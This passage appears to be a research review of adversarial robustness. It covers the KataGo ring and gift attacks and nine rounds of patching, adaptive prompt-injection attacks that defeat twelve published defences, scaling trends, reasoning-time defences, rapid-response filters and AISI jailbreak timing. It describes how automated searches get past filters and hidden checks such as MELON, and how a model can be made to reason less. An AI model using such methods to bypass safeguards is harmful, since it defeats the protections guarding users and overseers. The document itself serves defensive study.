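They then trained some networks to base their answers on the same parts of a picture as people do, using maps of those parts that volunteers had made for nearly 200,000 pictures. For one common design, the average alteration needed to fool a network trained this way was 14.7, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained one, but the network trained on the maps was 14% more accurate on unaltered pictures. This method therefore seems to offer some protection with less loss of accuracy than adversarial training. However, the researchers attacked each picture with only three steps of search, and a more thorough attack might have found smaller alterations that worked.

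Robust networks don't necessarily categorize pictures as people do, either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 of the top-ranked robust networks on 1,008 pictures. They agreed with people on 60.7% to 73.2% of judgements. Because people differ among themselves, the highest agreement possible was 86% to 88%. The more robust networks agreed with people no more than the others did, but a trend is harder to detect when all 17 are highly ranked.

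An earlier dispute shows how easily such experiments can exaggerate the similarity between people and machines. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could reliably anticipate the labels that machines would give to adversarial pictures, even ones that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and varied from person to person. People seemed to be making educated guesses based on features such as colour and the few answers available. When the researchers controlled for this, agreement fell almost to chance. The experiments by Elsayed's and Gaziv's groups also offered only two or nine answers, but they used upside-down alterations and alterations from ordinary networks as controls, which makes guessing a less likely explanation of their results.

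### From pictures to persuasion

People and robust networks share a limit in vision largely because an attacker who can alter a picture enough can change what it shows. A shared limit seems as likely for text when the message contains no evidence of the deception. If a fraudster copies a supplier's invoice perfectly and changes only the account number, neither a clerk nor an AI assistant can detect the fraud from the invoice alone. Both would have to check elsewhere, for example by phoning the supplier.

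Persuasion often works even when people have the evidence in front of them. A clerk may know she should phone the supplier before paying, yet still pay right away because the caller sounds like her boss and is angry. She perceives the request correctly but acts on it unwisely. The vision experiments didn't cover this kind of error, because they measured only what people saw. Elsayed and colleagues speculated that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the politician look more or less trustworthy, but they didn't test this.

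The training formula is also harder to apply to language because it needs a set of permitted alterations and a label that stays correct for all of them. With pictures, the 8-level limit provides both, except in the invalid cases. With text, changing "now" to "not" can reverse an instruction, while a completely rewritten email can make the same dishonest request. The right response may also depend on facts outside the message, such as whether the sender has the authority to make it. A developer can train a model on many examples of manipulation, but can't define "every small change to this email" and search for the worst one the way the program does with the horse picture.

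Elsayed's subjects mostly recovered when they could look for longer, because the picture stayed the same while they examined it. But a con artist can use extra time to answer objections and build trust, so a longer conversation may leave the victim more vulnerable than a short one.

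## Experiments with Go programs patched round after round

For an attacker, the board game Go is between a picture and a conversation. The attacker acts over many turns and can respond to the other side's moves, as a con artist can, but the game ends with a clear winner. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

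Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected robustness to be easier to achieve there than almost anywhere else. The best programs play far better than any person, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. An image classifier loses some accuracy on ordinary pictures when it is made robust, but in Go, playing well and being hard to beat don't conflict in any basic way. The attack the researchers most wanted to stop was also simple enough that a beginner can learn to counter it.

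### The ring

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker, a network less than a fortieth of KataGo's size, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn from its own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but couldn't read its parameters.

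The researchers' first attacker lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked the trick with a fixed rule that forbids KataGo to pass while the outcome could still change. They then trained another attacker against the patched program, and it found a weakness that has been much harder to fix.

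In this second attack, which researchers call cyclic, the attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside, captures it by filling the last empty point next to it, and usually wins the game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first. But according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo misses many chances to do so and keeps rating its position as winning for many moves after the ring is lost.

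KataGo looks ahead before each move, and a "visit" is roughly one future position that it examines. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97% of games against it. Even at 10 million visits, the attacker won 72%. The attacker was weak enough at Go that amateurs beat it. The same attack worked on other leading programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out by hand.

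### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began patching the weakness in December 2022. He started 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-written positions containing rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players reported new variants. By May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker, even without search. Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker against this version, and the retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

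Tseng and colleagues then tested a retrained attacker against the December 2023 version of KataGo. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. They trained another attacker from an early copy of the original that hadn't yet learned to build rings. This one got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from capturing back. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell quickly when KataGo searched more.

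Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. The researchers then trained a third attacker, which built larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training it took 9% as much computation as training KataGo.

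That 9% includes all the computation used on the earlier attackers from which this one was developed. The new training alone took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work for one graphics processor of a standard type), or about 0.7% of the computation behind KataGo, compared with 1,098 GPU-days for the attack on the December version. Tseng and colleagues don't think this means the May version was easier to exploit. They suspect that the earlier attacker had been trained for longer than necessary and had happened upon a narrow trick that was hard to improve.

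### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu mainly wanted a strong program, so he gave the patch only a small part of the training. Tseng and colleagues put robustness first. They took KataGo's 2022 network and trained it against the original attacker until its results stopped improving. It played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. Then they retrained the attacker against the repaired program. They ran this cycle nine times in total.

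| Round | Repairing KataGo (GPU-days) | Finding the next attack (GPU-days) | Most search the attacker faced in training (visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

In the first four rounds, the attackers started against a partly repaired KataGo. From the fifth round on, they started against the fully repaired version, which was using very little search. They moved on to a stronger opponent once they were winning often enough. The last column therefore roughly shows how far each attack got.

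If patching were using up a limited supply of weaknesses, each attack should take more computation than the last. For a while, this seemed to be true. The first attacker reached 1,024 visits in 238 GPU-days, while the fifth had reached only 32 after 862. But the ninth reached 512, and the finished attacker could also beat every earlier version of the program at 4,096 visits, including those that had seemed to resist attack. Tseng and colleagues think the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers had probably got stuck refining a poor version of the trick. They also stopped some rounds early to save computation. Because each round had only one run and no fixed stopping point, we can't tell from the table whether the computation needed for an attack was rising slowly or not at all.

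The ninth attacker won 59% of games against the final program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it and all its predecessors took 26% of the computation used to train the program it beat. Its win rate is remarkable because it wins by building rings that an amateur could break. The unpatched KataGo of 2022 beat the final program more often, in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, but it did so by playing well, and the patches had made the final program slightly weaker at ordinary Go.

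A real attacker might not have access to the eight intermediate versions. To imitate such an attacker, the researchers trained another one against the final program alone. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using about 5% of the program's computation, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. A second attacker, trained from a different starting point, won 91% and 5% respectively.

### How much the patches achieved

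These last results are some of the best evidence that the patches had an effect. Against the unpatched KataGo, the original attacker made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that also worked against much deeper search. Neither of the fresh attackers had a similar breakthrough before its progress stalled. They might have with more training, and the ninth attacker's success proves that KataGo still had weaknesses to find.

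The defences also worked very well against attacks used in their training. With a moderate amount of search, each patched program beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95% of the time, and it usually beat all the earlier attackers too. The forum post *Beyond the Board* reports that new attacks took more computation to find than the original attack on an undefended KataGo. This is true at high levels of search, but at 256 visits one of the new attackers learned to beat the final program sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unpatched one.

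Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the game records and tried to reproduce the attacks without a computer's help. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 version at 512 visits with the ring attack made for it. With the later attack, which uses a larger ring, he beat the same version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, so how hard it was for him to exploit depended on which variant he used. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo hardly searched at all.

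### A different kind of network

KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. A ring of stones can stretch across much of the board, so it seemed plausible that such a network would evaluate it badly. A transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, can relate any two points directly. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer from scratch. It reached the level of a strong professional and won two of three games against professional players.

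The new transformer program lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits to an attacker retrained to beat it. Training the original attacker and then retraining it took 467% as much computation as training the program, which the researchers had trained only briefly. The retraining alone took about 73% as much. But even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, so the new program had evidently acquired the same weakness without anyone copying it from KataGo.

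The researchers also built a position on a small 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance on average. When they swapped one stone so that the ring was no longer closed, it correctly gave White 1.7%. So the size of a full board wasn't the only problem. FAR.AI had asked whether robustness rises as fast as capability. Over the course of training, the transformer became stronger at Go but more vulnerable to the original attacker.

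### One trick or many

A person would see nearly all these attacks as the same trick, and anyone who knew how to beat one ring attack could almost certainly beat the rest, whatever the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the patched programs did not learn such a general defence. The programs had trained on many games that depended on recognising a ring, but they still failed when the details changed.

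A ring attack can vary in many details. The ring may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and the group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided. Ten such features with two options each would give 1,024 kinds of ring. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer points out that the attack on the transformer and one of the new attacks on the program patched nine times are still ring attacks, and doubts that the variant a particular attacker settles on means much. An attacker has no reason to look for a second variant once the first one wins.

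Extra search doesn't necessarily help either. In the gift attack, the loss follows a small, fixed number of moves after the mistake, so a program that searches further ahead will detect it in advance. With a ring, the fatal mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so the program may not detect the loss until it is too late to prevent it.

With convolution ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so its opponent always has the same blind spots. If that opponent can't exploit a ring, KataGo never loses a game by misjudging one.

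One experiment complicates this explanation. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, both trained on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Each network then played 720 games against the original ring attacker, starting from 24 openings in which a ring was already on the board. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games, so learning from human games didn't protect it, perhaps because strong players rarely let such rings form. However, both networks were much smaller than KataGo's and may have lost some games simply because they played weakly.

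The hybrid did much better, losing only 23.91% of its games. But this was a static attack, because nobody retrained the attacker against the hybrid. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked fairly safe when it lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, but it lost 78% after they retrained the attacker. Ju and colleagues suggest testing their network against other adversarial strategies.

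### Remedies that nobody has yet tried on KataGo

Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as repairing the program (5,114 GPU-days against 282). This gives Tseng and colleagues some hope that a program might become fully robust by training on enough attacks, with the main obstacle being the computation needed to find them. They suggest methods that skip the search for a complete winning game. For example, a developer could disturb the network's internal signals as an attack might, and train the network to play well regardless.

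The ratio matters less to a developer who doesn't have to find the attacks. Wu could add variants that online players had found, which left only the repair to do. But the variety of attacks seems to matter more here than their number. The program might learn as little from hundreds of attackers that all build square rings in the same corner as the agent in the Waterloo experiment learned from its repetitive collection of attacks.

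Another proposal is to replace self-play with a population of opponents. One such method keeps a growing collection of strategies and trains each new one to beat a mixture of the others, which exposes obvious weaknesses sooner. A related approach, which researchers have used for Stratego, aims directly for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Stratego has even more possible courses of play than Go. It is an open question whether either method would discover ring attacks by itself.

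The researchers also propose defences that update during use. In all these experiments, KataGo stayed frozen while the attacker practised against it, so the attacker could lose thousands of games in a row without penalty. A program that learned from its losses would at least change as the attacker practised, although an opponent might deliberately teach it bad habits.

### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has continued to change, mostly to improve its playing strength. The software gained experimental support for training transformers, according to its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*. A full transformer network followed. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, credits the network with much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. But the announcement is advertising, and a general improvement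 in fights needn't extend to rings. Tseng and colleagues' result gives some reason to doubt that a transformer is enough, though they allow that a much deeper one might be.

An earlier release added an optional memory that comes closer to updating during use. If a user studying a game follows a line of play and KataGo finds a good move there that it had overlooked, it takes that move into account when the user returns to an earlier position. KataGo's notes describe the memory as an aid to analysis, and it is off by default. It lets the program correct a blind spot without retraining, but only after someone has led it to the relevant position.

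### From Go to chatbots

Gleave argues that a problem nobody can solve in Go will be no easier to solve in chatbots. This argument works best against the belief that more capable systems are automatically more robust. KataGo played Go far better than any human, yet after several rounds of patches it still lost in ways an amateur would have avoided. A developer can't assume that a chatbot will avoid this problem just because it is smarter than the last one.

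The experiment is less useful for predicting what patching can eventually do. It tested only light patching, since the nine repairs took about 1.3% as much computation as training the original network. It also gave the attacker nearly ideal conditions: a target network that didn't change and as many practice games as the budget allowed. The provider of a hosted chatbot can watch for someone who makes thousands of similar attempts and can change the model while those attempts continue. The conditions in Go are quite realistic for a model that anyone can download.

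Go also leaves less room for error than many jobs do. KataGo has to move on every turn and can lose the whole game by misjudging a single group. A chatbot that is unsure about a request can ask a question, refuse, or pass it to a person. This makes its task easier in one respect, but each time it refuses an honest request, it fails to help someone, a problem that has no equivalent in Go.

The biggest difference between KataGo and a chatbot may be that a chatbot can use language. An amateur can learn to beat the ring attack from a sentence or two of advice, because she already knows what a group, a ring and a capture are. KataGo can't take advice, so it has to learn the general idea from examples, and so far it has learned the examples instead. A chatbot can be given a description of a whole class of tricks, and its training data already includes many accounts of fraud. If it can apply such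 a description to cases it has never seen, a patch might cover far more variants than any of KataGo's did.

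## Experiments with defences for language models

The easiest way to patch a chatbot is to tell it what to ignore. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, some of this kind and others more elaborate. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

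### Twelve defences and the attacks that beat them

Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of a text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles messages, travel bookings and the like while an outsider plants instructions in what it reads. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

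Part of that jump arises because a fixed attack gets one try at each task, while the adaptive attack counted as a success if any of up to 800 tries worked. The 1% was also measured on a model already trained to resist injections. The defences looked weaker on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary commercial model, where the fixed attacks still worked on 28% of tasks with Spotlighting and 21% with Prompt Sandwiching.

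The automated attacks follow the same loop. A program proposes a text, sends it to the defended system, scores how close it came to working, and revises the most promising attempts. One version calculates its revisions from the target's internal parameters. Another trains a language model to attack by rewarding it for success, and a third asks a language model to rewrite earlier attempts. Nasr and colleagues argue that these existing methods are enough to break a defence when they are adapted to it.

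| Kind of defence | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filters | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel 100%, MELON 89% |

For defences tested on several models, the table gives the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different tasks and attacks.

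Hidden checks depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action must have come from the planted text, and MELON raises the alarm. Against MELON on Meta's Llama 3.3, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the researchers let it use the published description. A defence can therefore weaken when its details leak or its inventors publish them.

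PIGuard, the most resistant filter, also caused one of the largest drops in ordinary task completion. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of these tasks when unprotected but only 39% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard's modest protection would last if the filter were tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences. The fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. Adaptive attacks on it succeeded on 75% of tasks without a defence, and on between 47% and 81% with one, depending on the defence. The researchers expect that a larger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't try one.

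They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents in 40 challenges. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text, but weren't told whether a defence was in place. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

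The share of submissions that succeeded is harder to interpret. With PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions worked, compared with 9.3% without it. Perhaps more skilful people attempted the defended version, or the same people had learned from the undefended one, since the filter presumably didn't make the agent easier to fool. Against GPT-5 in one travel scenario, the rate was 0.0% to one decimal place. That is consistent with the claim that people beat every scenario only if this one received more than 2,000 submissions and at least one worked.

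The study was designed to find out whether the defences could be broken, so it gives little idea of how hard a real criminal would find it to break them. The attackers had generous budgets, and the researchers didn't record how much money the attackers spent or how much computation they used. The automated search also received a lot of feedback, including the filters' confidence scores. The results don't show that every protection fails, because the researchers left out designs that commit an agent to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. They left these out because attacks on them would be bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks.

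### Who gains when both sides spend more

Even a defence that always breaks might be worth having if the effort needed to break it rose quickly enough. In 2023, FAR.AI asked how fast robustness grows with resources. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), a team led from FAR.AI, provided some measurements in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They varied the size of the model and the computation spent on adversarial training and on attacks.

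The experiments used two families of models that anyone can download. The Pythia models came in ten sizes, from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Six of the seven tasks had two possible answers. The models judged whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two replies was more helpful, which of two replies was more harmless, whether two passwords matched, and which of two words was longer. The seventh task tested whether a chatbot refused harmful requests. For the six classification tasks, the attack success rate was the share of examples that a model got right before the attack and wrong afterwards. Most of the attacks added a short string of characters to the end of the text.

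Larger models that hadn't been trained against attacks weren't reliably safer than smaller ones. When the task was classifying film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But when the task was detecting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth of its size.

Adversarial training worked much more consistently. In each round, the researchers created 200 new attacks against the current version of the model and added them to its training data. After five rounds, the attacks' success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same robustness.

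The comparison between attack and defence comes from a graph for the spam task. Let D be the computation that the developer spends on adversarial training, and A the computation per email that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. With both on logarithmic scales, a straight line of slope s means that

A = k × D^s

where k is a constant for each model. If s were 1, doubling D would double A, and neither side would gain when both doubled their spending. The slopes that Howe and colleagues measured were all below 1.

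Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.5 and that an attack requires 10 units after 100 units of training. Doubling the training to 200 units raises the requirement to 10 × √2, or about 14. An attacker who has also doubled his resources, from 10 units to 20, now has more than he needs and will succeed more often than before. To raise the requirement to 20, the developer would have to use 400 units of training.

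The slope shows who gains from extra spending, not who is ahead. The developer pays for training once and every user benefits, while the attacker in this graph pays again for each email.

Larger models had higher lines on the graph. Suppose the developer in the example uses the 200 units to train a larger model, and an attack on that model takes 30 units. The developer has doubled the units used for training, and the units needed for an attack have tripled, even though the line for each model still has a slope of 0.5. A developer who keeps moving to larger models could therefore narrow the attackers' advantage. Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage at every model size studied, but that defenders might eventually take it if the trend continues.

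This extrapolation is uncertain. Adversarial training takes so much compute for large models that the 12-billion-parameter model went through only five rounds, compared with 60 for one of the smallest, so its line, the most important on the graph, has the fewest points. The scaling law for image classifiers predicts a ceiling far beyond the sizes that anyone has tested, and a few straight lines can't rule out a similar ceiling for language models. The extrapolation also depends on the attacker continuing to use the method that the developer trained against. With a different attack, or the same one in a different part of the email, the slopes were worse for the defender. A better attack algorithm could lower all the lines at once.

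Attacking a larger model also takes more compute partly because every attempt requires running that model. This matters to an attacker using his own computers, but a chatbot's provider may charge very little per message. Most of these tasks also have a single right answer that a short string added at the end can't change. Howe and colleagues chose them for that reason and because such classifiers often serve as filters, but the tasks are very different from a conversation with a con artist.

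### Giving the model more time to think

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and their developers can let them do this for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra time protects the models from attacks. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used the company's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini and did not train them to resist the attacks.

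In the simplest experiments, the model receives an arithmetic problem and an instruction to ignore a marked passage, which the attacker can fill with anything. The attacker wins if the model gives a particular wrong answer, such as the right answer plus one. Attackers did better when they could write more or try more often. But for any fixed amount of effort, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model spent longer reasoning. The results were similar for instructions planted in web pages, where enough reasoning reduced the success rate to zero in most settings.

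Extra reasoning did little to stop the model from answering requests to misuse it. An attack program rewrote each forbidden request, often removing the obvious bad intent, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts however long the model thought. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the rules, because an answer may no longer break OpenAI's policy once the bad intent is gone. Even people judging the answers often disagreed about whether they broke it. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't close a loophole in it. An ordinary employee might well answer the reworded question too, so some of these successes wouldn't count against the model under the definition of human-robustness.

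Forty skilled people also tried to get o1-preview to break OpenAI's rules at five settings for how long it reasoned, without knowing which setting they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful attacks at each setting. On average, a success took 11.0 attempts at the shortest setting, about 16 at the three middle settings and 22.6 at the longest. Averages based on 20 successes can easily be off by a fifth, so the middle settings are indistinguishable from one another, but the rise from shortest to longest, roughly a doubling, is probably real.

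Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a way to make o1-mini think less, which made it easier to fool. The method worked less well on o1-preview, and a developer could watch for unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest level of reasoning effort, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in a typical case. The model sometimes seems to get stuck in a loop and waste the extra time.

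In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 smaller models that anyone can download. They made each model reason for a set number of tokens. When they raised this number from 100 to 16,000 for QwQ-32B, the share of planted instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. It also got better at keeping a secret that users tried to extract. Longer reasoning again made hardly any difference to how it handled harmful requests. The tests used fixed collections of attacks, so the results don't show what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

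Wu and colleagues think the models improved because their instructions told them to ignore commands in the data, and longer reasoning gave them more chance to notice and apply that rule. This may be why reasoning helped more here than extra search helped KataGo, which had no rule about rings of stones to apply.

If an attacker can read the reasoning, longer reasoning may do harm. A model might work out that it mustn't reveal a password and write the password down in the process. Suppose each token of reasoning has at least a probability p of giving away something it shouldn't. The chance that this happens somewhere in L tokens is then at least

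1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at 0.01%, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, one model's reasoning was free of the planted instructions about 90% of the time at the shortest length and less than 20% at the longest. For prompt injection, this is not necessarily a failure, because a model may mention an instruction only to reject it. Secrets are a more serious problem, because the harm occurs as soon as the attacker reads them. Many providers hide the reasoning, but Wu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes get the model to reveal it, and that some models already take actions with tools while still reasoning.

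Reasoning may also work best when combined with training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* proposes that extra reasoning adds more robustness the more closely the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. If so, even light training on attacked examples would make extra reasoning more useful, and a model with no such training would gain little from thinking longer. The experiments on models that accept pictures fit this prediction. This is encouraging for developers, but it also suggests that reasoning helps least with attacks unlike anything the model has seen.

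### Patching after a single example

A developer who can't prevent new jailbreaks might still block each one before it does much harm. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six known jailbreaking strategies. For each strategy, the defender received one successful example, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on it with other forbidden requests. The researchers then retrained a filter to recognise the variations and put it in front of three chatbots.

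The retrained filter cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks that used the same six strategies, and more than 15-fold for an unfamiliar version of each strategy, made for example by adding a further disguise. It blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. When the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used all the variations.

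This seems to contradict the Waterloo experiment, in which an agent learned less from a large, repetitive collection of attacks than from a smaller one. But the two studies tested their patches on different kinds of attack. Peng and colleagues used variants of the attacks their patch had learned from, and learning from many rewordings of one trick is good preparation for further rewordings. It may be little better than learning from a single wording when the test attacks are unfamiliar, as they were in the Waterloo experiment.

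The unfamiliar versions were also fixed in advance. No attacker in the study knew how the filter worked or could revise an attack after it failed, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers with these abilities might design something to exploit it. Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters a year later. At least three had been similarly trained on known attacks, but without fresh updates, and the adaptive search beat those three most of the time.

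However, rapid patching can work without making a filter robust if it blocks each attack soon enough. To do that, the provider has to notice the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower review can identify harmful answers after the chatbot has sent them. If the review misses them, the provider has nothing to base a patch on. Success also depends on what the attacker wants, because a patch can interrupt a fraud that takes weeks of help from a chatbot but comes too late if one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

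### Patches that carry over to new attacks

The experiments suggest that a patch protects against new attacks only if the training attacks were strong and resembled the new ones in relevant ways. Howe and colleagues trained models against a powerful attack that uses the model's internal parameters, and this also protected them against a weaker attack that works by a different method. Training on random strings of characters gave much less protection against the powerful attack. Its success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and fell by even less for larger ones.

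The defence also depended on where the attack string appeared. After training with attack strings at the end of the text, the larger models were also fairly resistant to strings placed 90% of the way through, while some of the smaller ones improved only slowly. No model was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning. A person who had learned to ignore a line of gibberish at the bottom of an email would presumably ignore it at the top too. Larger models therefore learn something more general from the same examples, but like the patched KataGo, they fall well short of learning the general idea.

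Nasr and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the three defences in their study that relied on training. The inventors of each had trained it mainly on attacks they generated with fixed methods or fairly weak searches. In image recognition, such training had failed as soon as attackers adapted, and even generating new attacks throughout training protected only against the kinds of alteration used in those attacks.

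A patch that blocks many old attacks may make new ones only somewhat harder to find. Nasr and colleagues measured this difficulty by the median number of attempts before the automated search first succeeded. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to resist injections. The training cut the success rate of the fixed attacks from 35% to 5%, but it raised the median number of attempts only from 14 to 37.

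On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 attempts with no defence and 14 with either of the defences that only add words, so these barely slow an adaptive attacker. The four filters raised the median to between 21 and 46. On GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 with no defence and 110 with MELON. These figures somewhat understate the difficulty, because they leave out the tasks on which the search never succeeded. Doubling or tripling the number of attempts needed is a small obstacle for attackers who can make hundreds automatically, but it would matter more to someone who can plant only one email and never learns why it failed.

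The best recent result is still from the Waterloo team's 2026 training method, against which persistent attackers succeeded on at most 10% of the vulnerable tasks. None of the 12 defences in the 2025 study came close to that, although the models and tasks were different. But the Waterloo team ran the attacks on its own defence, and most of the 12 had also done well when their inventors tested them.

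## Tests of released chatbots and agents over successive versions

A company that sells access to a chatbot usually combines several of these defences. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, runs filters alongside it, and watches accounts for signs of misuse. Outside testers can attack the whole combination, then do so again when the next version comes out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023, and part of its work is trying to break their safeguards.

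### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, AISI's red team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had attacked. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a jailbroken system answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The safeguards became harder to bypass. AISI describes attacks that sought help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's. A novice would probably need far longer.

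The comparison involves only two systems. AISI doesn't name them or say whether the same company made both, though the UK government describes the rise as one "between model generations". The expert broke the first system with a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second. If inventing a jailbreak for the first system would have taken two hours, then blocking the public jailbreaks would account for a factor of 12, and better resistance to new ones for a factor of only 3.5. A criminal would still face the full increase, but only the smaller factor would show how much harder it had become to find undiscovered weaknesses.

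Improvement among the testers has the opposite effect. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) says his red team at AISI develops more sophisticated attacks every time defenders make progress. If the team became twice as fast over the six months, the second system would have taken it 14 hours at its earlier speed.

At $150 an hour, seven hours of work to find the jailbreak would cost a little over $1,000. People could then reuse it without repeating that work. If 1,000 people used it before the developer blocked it, the cost would be about a dollar each.

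### Protection for a few subjects

The result depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. Davies reports that one model withstood his team for about five hours on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. This gap is nearly as large as the one between the two systems. The developer may have concentrated its safeguards on biological misuse.

Companies have concentrated their effort on biology partly because of the danger. AISI suggests that subjects with few innocent uses are also easier to guard, since a filter can block more requests without obstructing legitimate users. Even within a guarded subject, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. To be human-robust in Tseng and colleagues' sense, a system would have to resist manipulation on its worst-protected subject, so the seven-hour figure is weak evidence of whether any system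 is close.

Recent models from different companies also varied, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. The differences seem to come mostly from how much each company has invested in defence. AISI compared the models' scores on a hard science exam with their resistance to attacks from a public competition that it ran with the security firm Gray Swan. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies notes that the trend is slightly positive but far too weak to explain a 40-fold rise.

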